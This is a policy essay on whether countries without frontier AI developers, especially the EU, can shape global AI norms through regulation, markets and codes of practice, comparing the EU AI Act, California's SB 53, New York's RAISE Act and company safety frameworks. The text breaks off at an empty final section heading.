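# Does shaping global AI norms require building frontier models?

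## What influence over AI norms means, and who builds and regulates

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, train these models, and people in almost every country use them. Much of what matters about a model depends on decisions its developer makes before anyone else sees it. For instance, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, but the images may appear in any country. Governments that host no leading developer, especially in Europe, disagree about whether they must build frontier models to influence how the world makes and uses AI.

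In this debate, a norm is a rule or settled expectation about how developers build, test and release AI and how people use it, whether or not it is law. Examples include an EU statute and the practice among leading American developers of letting a British government institute test a model before release.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI middle powers" for places that host no frontier developer but still have influence as large markets, as regional rule-makers whose neighbours copy them, or as parties to international negotiations. The twenty include the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Kenya and Peru. Each must govern models from companies it "cannot license or tax".

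### Laws, conduct and values

A country that wants to influence AI norms may have any of three goals, and an argument that works for one can fail for another.

A country or bloc may want to change other countries' laws, either by having their legislatures borrow its definitions or by helping to draft a treaty that they sign. Schwab and colleagues trace the legal category "general-purpose AI" to the EU's AI Act of 2024, so a bloc without a frontier developer supplied at least some of the terms others now use to write rules.

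Or it may want to change what developers do, such as which dangerous capabilities they test for, how well they protect a model against theft, which outsiders they let check their work, and when and to whom they release a model. A government can try to change this conduct through law, persuasion or its own purchasing, and a rival developer can change it by example. This kind of influence is hard to measure because the leading companies already do some testing and security work for their own reasons, and a rule that requires only what they already do changes little.

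Finally, influence over AI norms can mean influence over the values a model expresses, which show in how it answers a question about a disputed border or weighs a patient's wishes against the family's. Developers shape these answers through the text they train on and through later training that rewards some replies over others. A government could try to influence the answers by law. It could also train its own model or adapt an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Adapting one needs far less money than training a frontier model.

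In practice, a state can influence one of these objects without influencing the others. A state that trains a national model decides what that model says but doesn't change any other model. A law on safety testing can apply to developers on another continent without affecting what their models say about religion. Advocates of sovereign AI (models or computing capacity that a state can run and change without another state's permission) tend to combine several aims. Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank, reports their reasons as economic competitiveness, the preservation of languages and cultures, national security, and the ability to shape global norms. A good model in Estonian would help preserve the language but might have no effect on global norms.

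### What "require" can mean

In its strict form, the claim that influence requires building means that no country without a frontier developer can shape any AI norm. A single counterexample would refute it, and the EU may provide one. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code on how to comply with the AI Act, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its signatories, and none of the three has its headquarters in the EU. If the code has changed anything that any of them does, the strict claim is false. That would still leave open how much influence a country can have without building, and over which norms.

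A weaker and more plausible claim is that building helps. A government with a frontier developer at home might have engineers who know which safety tests are feasible, a company it can regulate directly, and an alternative supplier to point to when a foreign one is difficult. These benefits should be compared with what the same money could achieve elsewhere. Supporters of a European "stack", the whole chain from chips and cloud services to models and applications, want €300 billion over ten years, according to Brookings. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models, runs on £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. The two sums buy very different things, and the stack is meant to do much besides shape norms, but anyone who argues for building as a way to gain influence has to show that the larger sum buys influence the smaller one cannot.

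Building a frontier model is probably not enough to give a country influence. A model that few people use gives its makers little power over others, and Brookings similarly argues that a values-based European alternative will succeed only if its products stay competitive at scale. A national model may also serve only as a symbol, raising a country's standing without giving it influence, which here means changing a law, a developer's practice or a widely used model's answers.

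Brookings takes a qualified version of the "helpful" view. It argues that complete control of the stack is unrealistic for anyone, including the United States, whose AI chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan that depend on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. It recommends that Europe hold on to the layers where it already has an advantage, which would give it enough leverage for a seat at the table. That leverage would come partly from lithography machines and would not require a frontier model.

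### Who builds

As of December 2026, American developers lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, 368, on a long-run index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model was Chinese, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 337. Raschka found that a publicly available proprietary model had first reached that score 93 days earlier. By the same measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, put the average lag of open-weight models in early 2026 at four months, which is close enough to suggest that the choice of index does not matter much. These estimates exclude models that developers have finished but not released, so the real gap is probably larger.

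No developer headquartered in the EU is at that frontier. The nearest is Mistral, a Paris company that released a preview of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026 and opened the weights later that month. *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026) reports that the model puts France third in the world, behind the United States and China. The ranking is correct but a little flattering. According to *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026), Artificial Analysis rated Large 4 the best model from outside those two countries but placed it behind open models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Mistral makes the narrower claim that Large 4 is the best open-weight model for coding.

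"At or near the frontier" is too vague for sorting countries, so Schwab and colleagues borrow a definition from California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 AI transparency law under which a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They count a jurisdiction as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had trained such a model by 30 July 2026, according to published outside estimates. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, which both train general-purpose models, fell below that threshold, so the researchers treat the two countries as boundary cases and keep them among the middle powers.

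Large 4 came out after their cut-off date, but rough arithmetic suggests that it would not change the result. Mistral trained the model for about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). To reach 10^26 operations in that time, or about 5.2 million seconds, each chip would have had to sustain about 4.8 × 10^15 operations a second, roughly its theoretical peak in the 8-bit arithmetic developers now often use for training. Real training runs rarely sustain half of that peak, so a total between 2 and 5 times 10^25 is more likely, unless Mistral did a great deal of further training outside those two months.

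The line is imperfect because it stays fixed while the frontier moves, and because a developer with better methods can build a stronger model with less computing. But outsiders can estimate which side of the line a company falls on, which is harder to do with "near the frontier".

Google DeepMind is hard to classify because it is based in London and develops Google's frontier Gemini models, but Alphabet, Google's Californian parent company, owns it. Schwab and colleagues count the United Kingdom as hosting no frontier developer, which follows if the parent's headquarters is what matters. That count is debatable, because their reason for the test is that a middle power cannot regulate at the point where developers create a model, and Parliament could in principle pass laws about what DeepMind's staff do in London. But Alphabet could move the work, and it would still control the company. *Guardrails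 for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, takes much the same view as Schwab and colleagues, that firms with headquarters in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, beyond the reach of British jurisdiction.

Still, Britain gains something from having the laboratory in London. The AI Security Institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Britain is therefore not a clean example of a country that gained influence with no frontier development on its soil. Its institute could hire people who were already there, which makes it weaker evidence that building does not matter.

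### Who regulates

The EU's AI Act is the main attempt by a middle power to bind frontier developers by law. It applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (see Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, 2026). In their sample, Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU that legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

The EU AI Act divides general-purpose models into two tiers. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give usable information to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. *Article 53* exempts free and open-source models from the first two duties, unless they are in the upper tier.

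That upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", and the law presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. Large 4, on the estimate above, would face the EU's strictest duties but would be too small to count as a frontier model in California. According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), providers must evaluate the model (including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, monitor and report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Nearly all of this concerns developers'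 conduct, and the Act has much less to do with the opinions a model expresses.

The Code of Practice turns these general duties into concrete steps. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for the few companies in the upper tier. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by some other means that it complies with the law. Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere have signed, along with the three American developers already mentioned. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

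The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is responsible for enforcement. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and order a provider to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the 3 percent limit applies. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes private technical talks with providers as the preferred tool, with formal powers kept for cases where talks are not enough. The Office has more than 125 staff, according to the Commission's *European AI Office*, but they include lawyers, economists and administrators, and several of its six units promote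 the use of AI and have no role in enforcement.

The UK government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 as a research organisation. It has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading models before and after release, checking, among other things, how much they can help with cyberattacks and whether their safeguards hold. But it lacks legal authority. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. The Commons committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety.

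## The case that builders set the norms

Developers' goodwill is a weak basis for influence, and some Europeans conclude that Europe needs frontier developers of its own. Cyron and Jitsev, who lead research groups at two centres of Germany's Helmholtz Association, give four reasons in *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models*. A foreign developer or its government can decide not to publish the next model, which would cut European science and industry off from the best tools. Nobody can reliably work out from a model's parameters alone why it behaves as it does, so assessing the risks takes people who have built such models. Public research on how frontier models come about needs an open pipeline, in which every training step can be inspected. And those who build the next generation of the technology are "helping to determine what it will look like and when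 it will arrive".

The point about shaping the technology bears directly on norms, whereas a country could gain access and scientific understanding without changing how anyone else behaves. Cyron and Jitsev give no example of a builder setting a rule or practice this way, so their claim needs testing against cases.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment wrote *The Moonshot* (2026) just after an American order shut off Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. He argues that if the best systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and no ally can rely on the United States to keep supplying them, then a country without its own frontier system is "at the mercy of those who build, own, and control" such systems. Under those conditions, a reasonable government would pay for one whatever the cost, which Leicht puts at roughly $500 billion over four years.

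Leicht disputes the argument's premises, though he thinks nobody contests its logic. A model some months behind the leaders may be good enough, access deals with Washington may hold, or a different technical approach may overtake the current one. He believes the evidence increasingly points to the bad case, but he still prefers access deals and expects that no group of governments will pay for the alternative.

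His essay is about dependence, so linking it to norms requires a further argument. A government that could lose access at any moment may hesitate to impose rules its supplier dislikes. This is plausible, but it means that owning a model helps a country protect its rules at home, which gives other countries no reason to adopt those rules.

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic gave three reasons for working at the frontier: the worst dangers may appear only in systems near human level, some safety techniques work only on large models, and convincing evidence of danger would also have to come from such models. It admitted that this research might speed up the release of dangerous technology. Later it argued that if one developer publicly adopts strong safeguards, others will feel pressure to match them, which it calls a "race to the top". On its policy page, Anthropic also argues that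 the political systems where developers build the most advanced AI "will shape the rules and norms that govern it". The company sells frontier models and supports export controls that would hold back Chinese competitors, so it has a stake in people accepting these arguments.

### Defaults, know-how and withholding

Builders influence norms most directly by choosing defaults. A developer decides what its model refuses to do and who may use it, and most customers accept those choices. In May 2025 Anthropic began running filters to block requests and answers that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. At the time, the EU had not yet published its Code of Practice, and neither California nor New York had a law on frontier models. In the post announcing the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that some other companies have built similar filters.

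Developers can also loosen their defaults without a legislative vote. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned earlier bans on military uses of their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety.

A developer loses much of this control when it publishes a model's weights. Mistral said in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that businesses downloading its models decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. The open European model that Cyron and Jitsev want would keep its European defaults only where users left them unchanged.

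Builders also know more about what is technically feasible. By running its weapons filters, Anthropic showed that a company could afford them, and legislators who want to require something similar can now cite a working example. But this knowledge has turned out to be more limited than the company expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue confidently that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models had come out by the time it finished. Organizations that don't train frontier models also have some of the relevant expertise. When Anthropic explained why it could not promise protection against theft by the most capable states, it cited a report from RAND, a research institute.

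Finally, builders can withhold a product. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Until then, the White House had opposed most AI regulation. According to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the White House then briefly explored a government review of the most capable models before release, and in June it settled for a voluntary scheme. The capability presumably alarmed officials as much as the restriction did, but they learned of both from a builder.

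Foreign governments have less say over such decisions. Britain's AI Security Institute had no pre-release access to a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. But the American government cut off Fable 5, so a state that hosts a developer can make the decision in the company's place. This gives the host state power over other countries, though that power is better suited to winning a concession than to getting them to adopt a particular safety test.

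### From company policy to statute

Early practice can also become the template for law. On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Such a framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does if it finds them. Anthropic built its policy from if-then commitments. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would apply stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven companies that have followed Anthropic.

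In May 2024 leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises linked to a summit in Seoul. CSIS counts twenty signatories and thinks the light wording probably reflects negotiation with the companies in the preceding weeks. The EU's Code of Practice came out in July 2025, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December. According to *The new frontier* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), an amendment that became law in March 2026 brought RAISE close to the Californian text.

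CSIS compared these documents with several other bills and proposals and found four duties in all of them. A developer must write a safety framework, publish it (often with parts removed), assess the risks of its models, and reduce the risks it finds. The documents differ more in whom they cover and what else they require.

| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 | RAISE, as amended March 2026 |
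|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Binding | Binding |
| Coverage | Companies that signed | Mainly models above 10^25 operations | Mainly models above 10^26 operations, from companies with over $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Time to report a serious incident | None set | 2 to 15 days, by severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
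| Whistleblower provisions | No | Yes | Yes | No |

SB 53 follows company practice closely. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it applies safeguards based on the results, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it reviews all this before releasing a model. These requirements are essentially the if-then commitments of 2023, with the details left to each company. The legislature acknowledged this source, finding that the major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks "an industry best practice" but that not all of them reported consistently enough.

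People disagree about how much AI rules borrowed from company frameworks. Anthropic claims only that the principles behind the frameworks helped to inform early policy, while Williams and Freund call the frameworks a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. Fine, in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, argues instead that California followed the EU's AI Act, as it had earlier followed EU privacy law.

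The dates weaken Fine's argument, at least on safety frameworks. The Act took effect in August 2024, but it states developers' safety duties in broad terms and leaves the detail to the Code. By then, California's legislature had drafted SB 1047, a stricter bill that required a safety protocol. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, before Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the Code's group on technical risk mitigation, began that work. Fine also finds little resemblance between the two laws in scope, risks and penalties.

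CSIS doubts that these texts had a single line of descent. It describes "coevolution", in which largely the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on all of them between late 2023 and 2025. Bengio had publicly supported SB 1047 before he worked on the Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after the veto. The threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's 2023 executive order. The California Legislature (2025) analysis of SB 53 lists three advocacy groups as sponsors and no developers.

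Coevolution probably describes the laws as a whole, but a company could still have invented their central mechanism. Anthropic's framework came before every other document in this sequence, and California's legislature named the practice it was turning into law. Governments and campaigners added fines, deadlines for reporting to the authorities, and other measures that a company could not easily impose on itself or its competitors.

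Builders' practice also seems to have limited what legislators could pass. CSIS finds that the strictest American proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes how SB 1047 would have created new liability for harms, required developers to build in a way to shut a model down, and required cloud companies to check customers' identities. SB 53, which became law, has none of these provisions. An earlier version required outside audits, but legislators removed that clause before the final vote. New York removed a similar clause after fierce opposition.

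The EU's voluntary Code asks signatories to use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they cannot find qualified people. Companies objected that this went beyond the AI Act. The exceptions are wide, but the EU, which has no frontier developer, still adopted a clause that California, home to most American frontier developers, dropped. Illinois has since made outside evaluation compulsory. A government that hosts the developers may find it harder to ask them for something they do not already do.

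### California and its companies

Singer and Phillips-Robins argue that California matters because the AI companies are there. They rank it with the federal government as one of the two jurisdictions best able to bind frontier developers, and since Washington has mostly declined to act, they think California has huge influence over national and even global policy. Singer was a lead writer of the report that SB 53 draws on. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) counts 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state.

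New York's amendment of RAISE is the best evidence for their view. When the state's legislature passed the law in June 2025, its definitions, duties and penalties differed from those in California's SB 53. Within months of SB 53's passage, the legislature rewrote RAISE to match it. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", named after California's capital.

But hosting is only one possible explanation. California was also first, and a second state that copies an existing law spares companies conflicting rules, wherever they are based. SB 53 applies regardless of where a company has its headquarters. New York, where none of the leading developers is headquartered, kept a reporting deadline of 72 hours against California's 15 days, so a company subject to both laws has to meet New York's deadline for most incidents.

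Hosting AI companies probably helps a government most with enforcement. A Californian court can easily reach a company whose offices and staff are in California, and most of the whistleblowers SB 53 protects work there. European governments lack this practical advantage. New York's example doesn't suggest that it is necessary, but New York is an imperfect guide for the EU because it can rely on American courts to enforce its judgments against American companies.

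### Followers, competitors and states

Even if building brings influence, Leicht doubts that second-tier developers get much of it. He notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now rents computing power to Anthropic, and he thinks no second-tier developer is regarded as a strategic asset, even in its own country. In his view, a "fast-follower", which stays a few months behind the frontier, solves the wrong problem. If the US government cuts off access to frontier models, the follower cannot see what it is supposed to copy, and if access stays open, importing the best model is cheaper than building a worse one.

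Leicht concedes that followers weaken American leverage a little and are useful where the very best model is unnecessary. A follower can even affect legislation. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, New York's legislators added models trained on another model's outputs to a draft of RAISE, and CSIS thinks R1 was the likely reason. The legislators later removed that passage. DeepSeek worried the people writing the rules but did not help write them.

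A developer can set norms without having the strongest model. When Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was generally considered the strongest model, but Anthropic was close enough for competitors to take notice, and it was the first to publish such a framework. A European developer in a similar position might do the same, but there is no comparable example of success by a developer as far behind as Mistral.

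A more serious objection is that competition can change the norm-setter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a "public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place. On 24 February 2026 the company dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company kept its existing safeguards, but it turned some stronger measures that it had once promised to take alone, such as security against theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry.

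Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Williams and Freund agree that this escape clause existed, but say Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. They came to support the new version, mainly because it requires regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, including some used only inside the company. They still worry that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. In July 2026 Axios reported that AI companies were retreating from safety pledges, but that does not establish that Anthropic's decision was the cause.

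On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic launched its public share offering, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the organisers' newsletter, reports that more than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that it warns could escape human control, of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cite the February decision among their reasons. "Quietly" is an exaggeration, since the company announced that change in a long public post. The lobbying charge is harder to dismiss, because a company that helps to write the template for a law has good reason to favour rules it can already meet. If the charge is right, it supports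 the claim that builders shape norms, but it also gives outsiders less reason to welcome the result.

Anthropic has continued to turn its own practice into proposals for law. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for laws that would go beyond those of California and New York by requiring regular risk reports and independent evaluation. Anthropic had added such reports to its own policy only four months earlier. In that revised policy, it also concedes that the best way to make the whole industry safe is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, with countries harmonising their rules. That is an odd conclusion for anyone who hopes to set norms by building, because it gives regulators the decisive role.

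SB 53 offers only partial protection against a retreat. It requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and to justify any material change within 30 days, but it lets them set their own thresholds. A developer can therefore loosen its standards as long as it explains why. A publicly funded European developer might be freer to maintain its standards, and Leicht expects that his project would feel less pressure to chase consumers than American companies do. But it would also start well behind them, and governments would be impatient for results.

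The argument also tends to treat the influence of companies as the influence of the states that host them. Anthropic's framework spread while the American federal government was moving towards deregulation, and the company complained that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction in Washington. The United States therefore did not choose the norm, even though it hosted the company that set it. Hosting the company did put the government in a better position to act. When more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, they addressed the American government (Fortune, 2026).

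Europe has had the reverse experience. The EU is a leader in regulating AI safety, but the Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral, a European developer, last on safety in its summer 2026 index. Mistral objects that the index penalises open models. Even allowing for that, having a European developer has not so far produced an example of European safety practice. A government that wanted a developer to spread its norms abroad would probably have to own or direct it. Leicht's plan does provide for public ownership, with a senior official from each member country to speak for its government. But he would keep those officials out of the technical work, where many of the choices about how a model behaves are made, because he fears that bureaucracy would slow it down.

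## The case that large markets set the norms

The EU can also try to influence developers through access to its customers. Companies that want to sell there must obey its rules, and in some industries they have found it simplest to follow those rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who named this the "Brussels effect", defines it as "the EU's unilateral power to regulate global markets". Her theory does not require Europe to have a leading company in the industry. If it holds for frontier AI, the EU can change how American developers treat users in Brazil or India without training a model of its own.

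Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, quotes this definition and points out that people often use the term loosely. Bradford mainly means the de facto effect, in which companies choose to apply EU rules outside the EU. In the de jure effect, other legislatures write similar rules into their own laws. If OpenAI obeys the AI Act for customers in Germany, it is only following the law. It would be a de facto effect if the company also changed something for customers in Brazil, where the Act does not apply.

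### Five conditions

Bradford expects this to happen only if five conditions are met, which *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) sets out. The market must be large enough that companies want to be in it. The EU must be able to design and enforce its rules. The rules must be strict enough that a company following them will usually satisfy other countries' rules too. Regulation must not drive away the business it targets. Finally, it must be hard to sell one version in the EU and another elsewhere.

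The EU is a large market for AI. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) put its share of the world AI market at no less than 15 percent, equal to its share of world GDP. Spending data suggested about 20 percent for Europe as a whole, and the European Commission's estimate was 22 percent. These figures predate ChatGPT and cover far more than frontier models, but few companies would willingly give up a market of that size. A smaller middle power, such as Kenya or Peru, has much less leverage over them.

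Siegmann and Anderljung add that, for rules to spread, the companies must sell across borders. EU rules on chemicals spread because the chemical industry is global, while rules on metals did not, because metal producers mostly sell within their own region. Frontier AI is more like chemicals. It also has few producers, which may make it easier for them to settle on the same policy. Google and Facebook applied the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech worldwide, although that code was voluntary, like the Code of Practice.

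Regulatory capacity is less certain. A badly written law costs more to follow and is less likely to be copied, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* treats good regulation as a prerequisite for serving as a model. Enforcement matters too, since a company that can ignore a rule in Europe has no reason to apply it elsewhere. The EU's enforcement record is mixed. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which found that 98 percent of major privacy cases referred to Ireland, where many technology companies have their European headquarters, remained unresolved. The AI Office avoids that bottleneck because frontier developers answer to it directly, but its powers are still new.

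The rules on general-purpose models are strict partly because ChatGPT happened to come out before the law was finished. The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated only applications of AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, the European Parliament added a tiered regime for the models themselves in June 2023, amid the urgency that ChatGPT had created. The resulting rules go further than California's SB 53 in some respects, such as their lower computing threshold and their copyright duties.

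Almada and fellow legal scholar Anca Radu question the Act's strictness for a different reason. The EU has limited powers to legislate on fundamental rights, so other countries may protect those rights more strongly than the Act does. A company that followed EU rules would then have to do more in those countries. This objection probably matters more for hiring software, where discrimination is a central concern, than for tests of whether a model can help build a weapon.

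Bradford calls the fourth condition inelasticity. Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), which proposes a rival theory of how EU standards spread, explains it as producers' limited ability to move their activities away from the regulated market. A developer cannot avoid the AI Act by moving its headquarters, but it can stay out of the EU market or launch there late. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan of Meta as saying that the Code's "over-reach" would throttle the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe. Google's Kent Walker also warned of slower deployment but committed the company to signing.

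Companies have a reason to exaggerate such warnings while they are lobbying. But delaying a launch costs a developer less than leaving the market, since it gives up only a few months of European revenue. A European frontier developer might help the EU as a regulator here. If Europeans had an equally good model to switch to, an American company that stayed away would lose customers, perhaps permanently. At present the EU has to rely on American developers taking customers from one another.

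### One version or two

Whether a product is divisible depends on what it costs to divide it. Suppose a company earns a profit P in the EU before the cost of complying with EU rules. Complying everywhere would cost G, complying in the EU alone would cost E, and running a second version for the rest of the world would cost V. The company applies EU rules everywhere if

G < E + V and G < P.

The first inequality means that one version is cheaper than two, and the second means that staying in the EU is worth the expense. G includes any sales the company loses elsewhere because customers there prefer the unrestricted product. This simplifies Siegmann and Anderljung's comparison, which sets out revenues separately and includes the cost of meeting other countries' rules.

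In the following invented example, P is 2,000, G is 250 and E is 100.

| What the company does | Cost if a second version costs 300 | Cost if a second version costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows EU rules everywhere | 250 | 250 |
| Follows EU rules only in the EU | 400 | 105 |
| Leaves the EU | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The company follows EU rules everywhere if a second version would cost more than 150, which is the extra cost of complying everywhere rather than only in the EU. If a second version would cost less, the company follows EU rules only in the EU. If EU profit were only 80, the company would leave the EU market in either case.

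Doubling the EU profit to 4,000 would change neither choice. A large market keeps companies from leaving, but it does not by itself make them apply EU rules elsewhere. The cost of complying everywhere tends to grow with a company's business outside the EU. If G were 550, the company would split its product even when a second version cost 300. For this reason, Siegmann and Anderljung look at the EU's share of the world market as well as its absolute size. A developer whose sales grow faster in Asia and America than in Europe has a growing reason to make a separate European version.

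The cost of a second version depends largely on how early in development the two have to diverge, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking". If a rule affects the training data, a company might have to train two models. If it requires only a notice that the user is talking to a machine, the company can easily add one for European visitors. Tesla was able to make regional versions even with cars, using a software update to restrict Autopilot in Europe to meet limits on driver assistance there while leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged. Companies can weigh the cost separately for each rule, so one part of a law may spread while another stays in Europe.

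### Privacy law as a precedent

Supporters of the theory most often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. The law cost foreign companies money. In a survey by the accounting firm PwC, which Siegmann and Anderljung cite, 68 percent of American companies expected to spend between $1 million and $10 million on compliance, and another 9 percent expected to spend more. But they could have spent all of it on their European customers, so the spending alone doesn't show that the law changed how they treated customers elsewhere.

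Better evidence of a de facto effect comes from a 2019 Princeton thesis by Jeremy Colvin, also cited by Siegmann and Anderljung. Colvin found that 58 percent of popular websites offered American users two rights from the GDPR, to have their data erased and to take it to another service. California has passed a similar law, which may explain part of this. The figure measures what websites offer, not how much they track people, and a website can delete data on request while still tracking every visitor who doesn't ask. The consent requests that many websites now show to visitors everywhere are not a measure of tracking either. These studies show that the visible parts of the GDPR spread, but not that companies tracked people outside Europe any less.

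By 2021, six countries, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand, had adopted rules similar to the GDPR, according to work by Greenleaf that Siegmann and Anderljung cite. China passed a law that year with comparable protections against companies, though not against the state. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, a report from a think tank critical of EU regulation, adds India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa. Any such count depends on how similar the laws have to be and on what counts as European influence. Some scholars credit an older Council of Europe convention with spreading the ideas behind the EU's earlier privacy law.

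The reason these countries copied the GDPR matters for AI. In Bradford's account, companies that already follow EU rules everywhere have a reason to lobby for similar laws abroad, so that local competitors face the same costs. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme, for which researchers had shown that this had happened. With the GDPR, governments had a more direct incentive. If the Commission declares another country's privacy law "adequate", meaning essentially equivalent to the EU's, personal data can flow there freely. ITIF cites a study that linked such decisions to increases in digital trade of up to 14 percent.

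The AI Act offers other countries no comparable reward for adopting similar laws, because a company may sell a compliant model in the EU whatever the law in its home country. Siegmann and Anderljung thought it implausible that the proposed Act would spread through this kind of reward. The GDPR is therefore a weaker precedent for the spread of AI law than the number of laws modelled on it would suggest.

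### Forecasts for AI

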